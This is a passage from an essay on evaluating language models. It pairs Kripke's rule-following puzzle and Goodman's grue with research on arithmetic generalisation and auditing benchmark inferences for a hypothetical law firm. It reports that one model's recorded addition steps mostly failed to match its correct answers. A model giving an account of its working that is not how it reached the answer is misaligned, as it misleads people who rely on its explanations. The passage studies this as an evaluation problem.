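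Dispositions are easier to study in a model than in a person, because an evaluator can run the same model on thousands of new sums. But the evaluator must get the right answers from a source other than the model, because otherwise any consistent error could count as success at a different task.

Kripke's answer, on Wittgenstein's behalf, appeals to shared practice. Other people say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on simple sums, and if his mistakes are not bizarre. This helps with the store credit, because the shop's accountant can decide what a correct entry is, just as software maintainers decided which patches they would merge. A benchmark cannot settle a new case, because it is a fixed record of past judgements about particular cases. People can also agree on the correct entry without knowing whether M will produce it.

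Goodman's solution to his puzzle is that "green" is better established (he says "entrenched") than "grue", because people have used it successfully in many more predictions. Kahane (1965), in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, argues that this solution is inadequate. Even so, if a benchmark's scores have predicted how well ten earlier models did in real use, an evaluator has a reason to trust them for the eleventh. That reason is weaker if the eleventh model works differently, and weaker still if the benchmark's record comes entirely from human test-takers.

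Causal knowledge is probably the most useful to an evaluator. Traces of metal in the crystal make an emerald green, and examining the stone doesn't change them. The examined emeralds would therefore still have been green if nobody had examined them, but they would not have been grue. Critics reply that a speaker of the grue language could make the same argument the other way round. *Counterfactuals and Grue* argues that this objection fails.

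An evaluator who knows how a model gets its answers can more easily tell which changes matter. A model that sends every sum to a calculator program should handle longer numbers if it copies them correctly. But usually nobody knows enough about a model's workings to be sure, so the evaluator has to test the model on numbers of different lengths.

### Forming a rule and applying it

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's puzzle to language models. They argue that success on a fixed set of examples, even unfamiliar ones, does not show that a model has learned the rule for further cases. They therefore test separately whether a model can form a rule and whether it can apply one. Their ten open-weight models have 135 million to 70 billion parameters, date from 2025 or earlier, and are well behind current models.

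One experiment used 214 GSM8K problems, each paired with a new problem that needs the same calculation. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's hens lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the paired problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The model first had to write a formula for Janet's problem, (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*, with the variables already assigned. It then had to use its own formula to solve the laboratory's problem.

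Testing only direct answers would have missed most of the difference between Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B on the new problems. When asked directly, they solved 91.6% and 90.2%, but when each had to use its formula, they solved 86.9% and 72.0%.

Larger numbers reduced success more. When the largest quantity in each problem had 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's success with its own formula fell to 43.5%. Of the 191 correct formulas it had written, it applied 181 correctly with ordinary numbers but only 90 with the large ones. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote the correct formula more than 85% of the time.

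In a control, Qwen3-32B received the large-number problems directly, with the same labelled quantities, and solved 45.3%, about as many as with its formula. This suggests that using a formula did little harm and that the failures more likely came from calculating with 13-digit numbers.

In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave the models an explicit rule for addition. At each step, the model adds the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, writes down one digit of the answer, removes the last digits and repeats. The models had to record every step and then give the sum. The rule is the same for every length, but longer additions take more steps. As the length increased from 5 to 35 digits, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% to 39%, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to 0%.

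The recorded steps were often wrong even when the sum was right. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with a correct record. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote a zero at every step, so its record led to 100000, but it gave the correct answer of 96460. Across sums of all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its last recorded step.

### A missing rule or a limit on carrying it out

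Barman and colleagues conclude that the models have not mastered general rules. They expect a model that has learned a rule to get gradually worse as practical limits such as memory begin to matter, and a model that has learned only the patterns in its training data to fail abruptly beyond them. This is a reasonable way to tell the two apart, but their results are mixed.

Suppose a model uses a sound method but makes errors on a small, fixed share of the digits. A 35-digit sum has seven times as many digits as a five-digit one, so a model that gets 90% of the short sums right should get about 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the long ones. Qwen3-32B got 39%, which is within the margin of error for 100 problems, so occasional errors could explain its decline. For Llama-3.1-70B, the same calculation gives 25%, but the model got none right, so it must have had a further difficulty with long numbers.

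The clearest drops in accuracy came from models that the researchers had trained on sums of limited length. Lucie-7B, trained on sums of up to 30 digits, got 98.6% of them right, but only 13.6% with one or two more digits and 2.3% with three or four more. Occasional slips cannot explain such a sudden drop. A small Qwen model trained on sums of up to 20 digits did much better when the researchers marked which column each digit belonged to. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 72.9% with one or two extra digits, and from 0% to 34.2% with three or four. The markers gave no information about carrying, so part of the difficulty was probably in lining up the digits. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer sums test both whether a model can represent long numbers and whether it can add them, and that their experiments do not fully separate the two.

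People fail on long sums too. Hardly anyone can add two 35-digit numbers in their head, and many would make a mistake on paper. We still say that they can add, because they use a method that works, can usually find a mistake when someone points it out, and do better with paper and more time. An evaluator could look for the same signs in a model. These experiments give only limited evidence of them, because the researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning. Asking for step-by-step working did not make up for this. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B got 14% of sums right when asked to show its working and 26% when it gave only the answer.

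The experiments also excluded software tools. A model that can run a program can add 35-digit numbers exactly with one line of code. Barman and colleagues accept that tools may extend what models can do, but consider this consistent with their argument, because a tool adds structure that past examples do not supply. Paper and schooling also add such structure for people. If every success is credited to outside help while every failure counts against the model, no result could count against their view. It is fairer to specify in the claim which tools the model had. Llama-3.1-70B cannot reliably add 35-digit numbers in the set-ups tested, and whether it can do so with a calculator is a separate question that is easy to test.

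The mismatch between Qwen3-32B's steps and its answers is stronger evidence than its falling accuracy, because it shows that the model usually did not carry out the procedure it was given. The model must still have some method for adding, since it got 594 sums right.

None of this confirms or refutes Kripke's argument. His sceptic would raise the same doubt about a model that added million-digit numbers, and about people. Testing can only rule out particular alternatives, such as that the model adds correctly only for numbers of up to 30 digits. That is usually enough for an evaluator, provided that someone has thought of the right alternatives.

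### Comparing the tested case with the new one

In the addition tests, the rule stays the same and only the length changes. A company that buys a model because of its benchmark score usually changes several things at once. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, proposes an audit for such cases. The evaluator divides the argument into steps and describes the source of each step (what someone observed) and its target (what the claim is about) under five headings:

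- The object is the system, such as a model alone, a model with a legal database, or the two together with a lawyer who checks the output.
- The population is the rule that determines which cases count, such as "requests about Ontario employment law".
- The conditions include the prompts, tools, settings and review instructions.
- The outcome is what someone records, such as a correct answer or an error in the final document.
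- The period covers the dates and the version of the system.

The evaluator then compares the descriptions of the source and target heading by heading. Both can be called "legal tasks" and still differ under every heading. Wherever they differ, the evaluator needs evidence that the criterion still applies despite the difference.

When two studies are successive steps in an argument, the evaluator also checks that the target of the first matches the source of the second. If they match, the evaluator then checks whether the two studies together support the argument's conclusion. The second study may rely on an assumption that the first contradicts, or both may have used the same test items, in which case they provide less independent evidence than they seem to. In Reynolds's example, twenty outputs from one version of a model are not evidence about twenty systems.

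Kane's argument-based account of validity can already accommodate all these assumptions, as Reynolds accepts. The audit adds a routine for finding them when different organisations produced the studies without planning for the studies to fit together.

### Why two supported inferences may not combine

Suppose one study shows that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts, and another shows that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches a legal database. Both results can be correct without establishing that the lawyers' final memos will be reliable, because neither study tested whether the search finds the important cases. The first study supplied the texts, and the lawyers in the second were checking for invented citations, which wouldn't reveal a missing case. If the search misses an important case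 on 20% of requests, a fifth of the memos will still have a serious defect.

Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) because the tools drew on trusted legal databases. One promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In a 2025 evaluation cited by Reynolds, Magesh and colleagues found that tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries. These rates are too old to describe current products, but they show that using a trusted database did not guarantee accurate answers.

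Combining the results of two studies can give a wrong prediction even when both cover the same systems, requests and outcome. Suppose system H has a high benchmark score and system L a low one. One study finds defects in 20 of 1,000 memos drafted by H and 180 of 1,000 drafted by L. The other finds that reviewers catch 180 of these 200 defective memos, or 90%. Applying the 90% rate to each system predicts that reviewers will miss 2 defective memos from H and 18 from L.

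But suppose H mostly leaves out relevant cases, which reviewers often miss, while L mostly invents citations, which they usually catch. They catch 10 of H's 20 defective drafts and 170 of L's 180. Each system then leaves 10 defective memos, so H no longer has an advantage. The benchmark score correctly predicted the number of defective drafts, and reviewers did catch 90% of them on average, but combining the two figures gave the wrong prediction for both systems.

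Reynolds expresses this with a formula. Let *B* be the benchmark score, *D* the state of the draft and *Z* the state of the final memo. Then

P(*Z* | *B*) = Σ P(*Z* | *D* = *d*, *B*) × P(*D* = *d* | *B*)

where the sum runs over the possible states *d* of a draft. The first study gives the last term. The other term is the chance of each final result given both the draft and the benchmark score, but the second study gives only the chance given the draft. Using the second study's figure is safe if, once the state of the draft is known, the benchmark score says nothing more about how the review will go. In the example, it says a great deal.

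The evaluator could have combined the two studies' results correctly if the first had counted missing cases and invented citations separately and the second had reported a catch rate for each. This is impossible when developers publish only a total score.

### A hypothetical law firm

Reynolds works through the audit with an invented example. A developer reports that a model scored high on legal reasoning. An employment-law group in Ontario is considering a product built on that model. The product would search the firm's database and draft one-page memos, and a lawyer would check every line. The firm wants to use it for requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and about how much notice an employee is due.

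The firm tests the product on 200 recent requests of each kind, none of them used during development. Before seeing any output, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo must cite. A memo has a serious defect if it omits one of these, if a cited source cannot be found, or if a cited passage does not support the point it is cited for. The product also drafts a second memo for each request, with similar but irrelevant cases added near the top of its search results.

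The firm sets its rule in advance. A use is supported if the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of final memos have a serious defect, and no final memo contains a citation that doesn't lead to a source. It is defeated if the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is above 3%, or if any final memo contains such a citation. Anything else is unresolved. All the results in the table are hypothetical.

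| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | 95% bound on the final rate | Memo citations that lead nowhere | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | at most 2.35% | 0 | supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | at most 3.11% | 0 | unresolved |
| Notice period, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | at least 5.90% | 2 | defeated |
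| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | at least 8.41% | 3 | defeated |
| Any request, later version of the product | not tested | not tested | none | not tested | unresolved |

The firm could use the product for termination clauses as long as it keeps the same review procedure and nobody changes the model or the database. It could not use it for notice periods, even though both kinds of request are "employment law". A single memo makes the difference between "supported" and "unresolved" in the first two rows, so the firm should keep the numbers alongside the verdicts. The firm also chose the 3% limit itself, and a firm with more to lose from an error might set it lower.

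The study does not show whether the developer's benchmark predicts performance at the firm. It included only one product, whose benchmark score was the same for all 400 requests, so the score could not explain why some memos were worse than others. The firm no longer needs the benchmark for this decision, because it has measured the work directly.

A completed audit can still rest on bad evidence. If the two lawyers had listed the wrong authorities, every row of the table could be misleading. The audit also depends on someone suspecting the right differences, and Goodman's puzzle shows there are always more differences than anyone can check. Reynolds accepts these limits and notes that nobody has yet tested whether evaluators who use the audit make better decisions.

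### Extending a claim or narrowing it

Sampling the new setting is usually the best choice when the evaluator has access to it. Before relying on M for store credit, the shop can have its accountant decide how to record 100 randomly chosen past returns, then compare M's entries with the accountant's. If M makes no mistakes, the shop can be about 95% confident that M's error rate on such returns is below 3%. If M makes no mistakes on 300, the limit is about 1%. A smaller sample can still reveal a common problem. Reynolds suggests that firms with little money combine a small sample with a trial period in which people do the work as usual and compare their results with the model's.

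When the new setting doesn't exist yet or is hard to reach, the evaluator can vary the features that might matter. For bookkeeping, this might mean adding longer invoices, foreign currencies and misleading notes from suppliers. The evaluator should hide at least one kind of variation from the developers while they adjust the system, or the test will only show that they prepared for it. The evaluator should look at individual items as well as the average. Reynolds describes an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the average score typically changed by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions typically moved by nearly seven, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

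To support a claim about several systems, an evaluator has to test several of them. Running M a thousand more times gives a more precise estimate for M, but little information about its successor. To find out whether a benchmark predicts bookkeeping errors in general, the evaluator has to test a range of models on both the benchmark and the bookkeeping work. When a developer releases a new version of M, the shop can reuse its sample of returns, its accountant's answers and its scoring rule, but it has to run the new version on the returns.

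If none of this is practical, the evaluator can narrow the claim. This takes the least work, but it is open to abuse, because almost any system will pass if someone keeps removing the cases it fails. Reynolds therefore recommends choosing the narrower claim before seeing the results. For example, the shop might decide in advance that if M fails on store credit, the shop will use it only for sales and ordinary refunds, and the accountant will enter the rest by hand.
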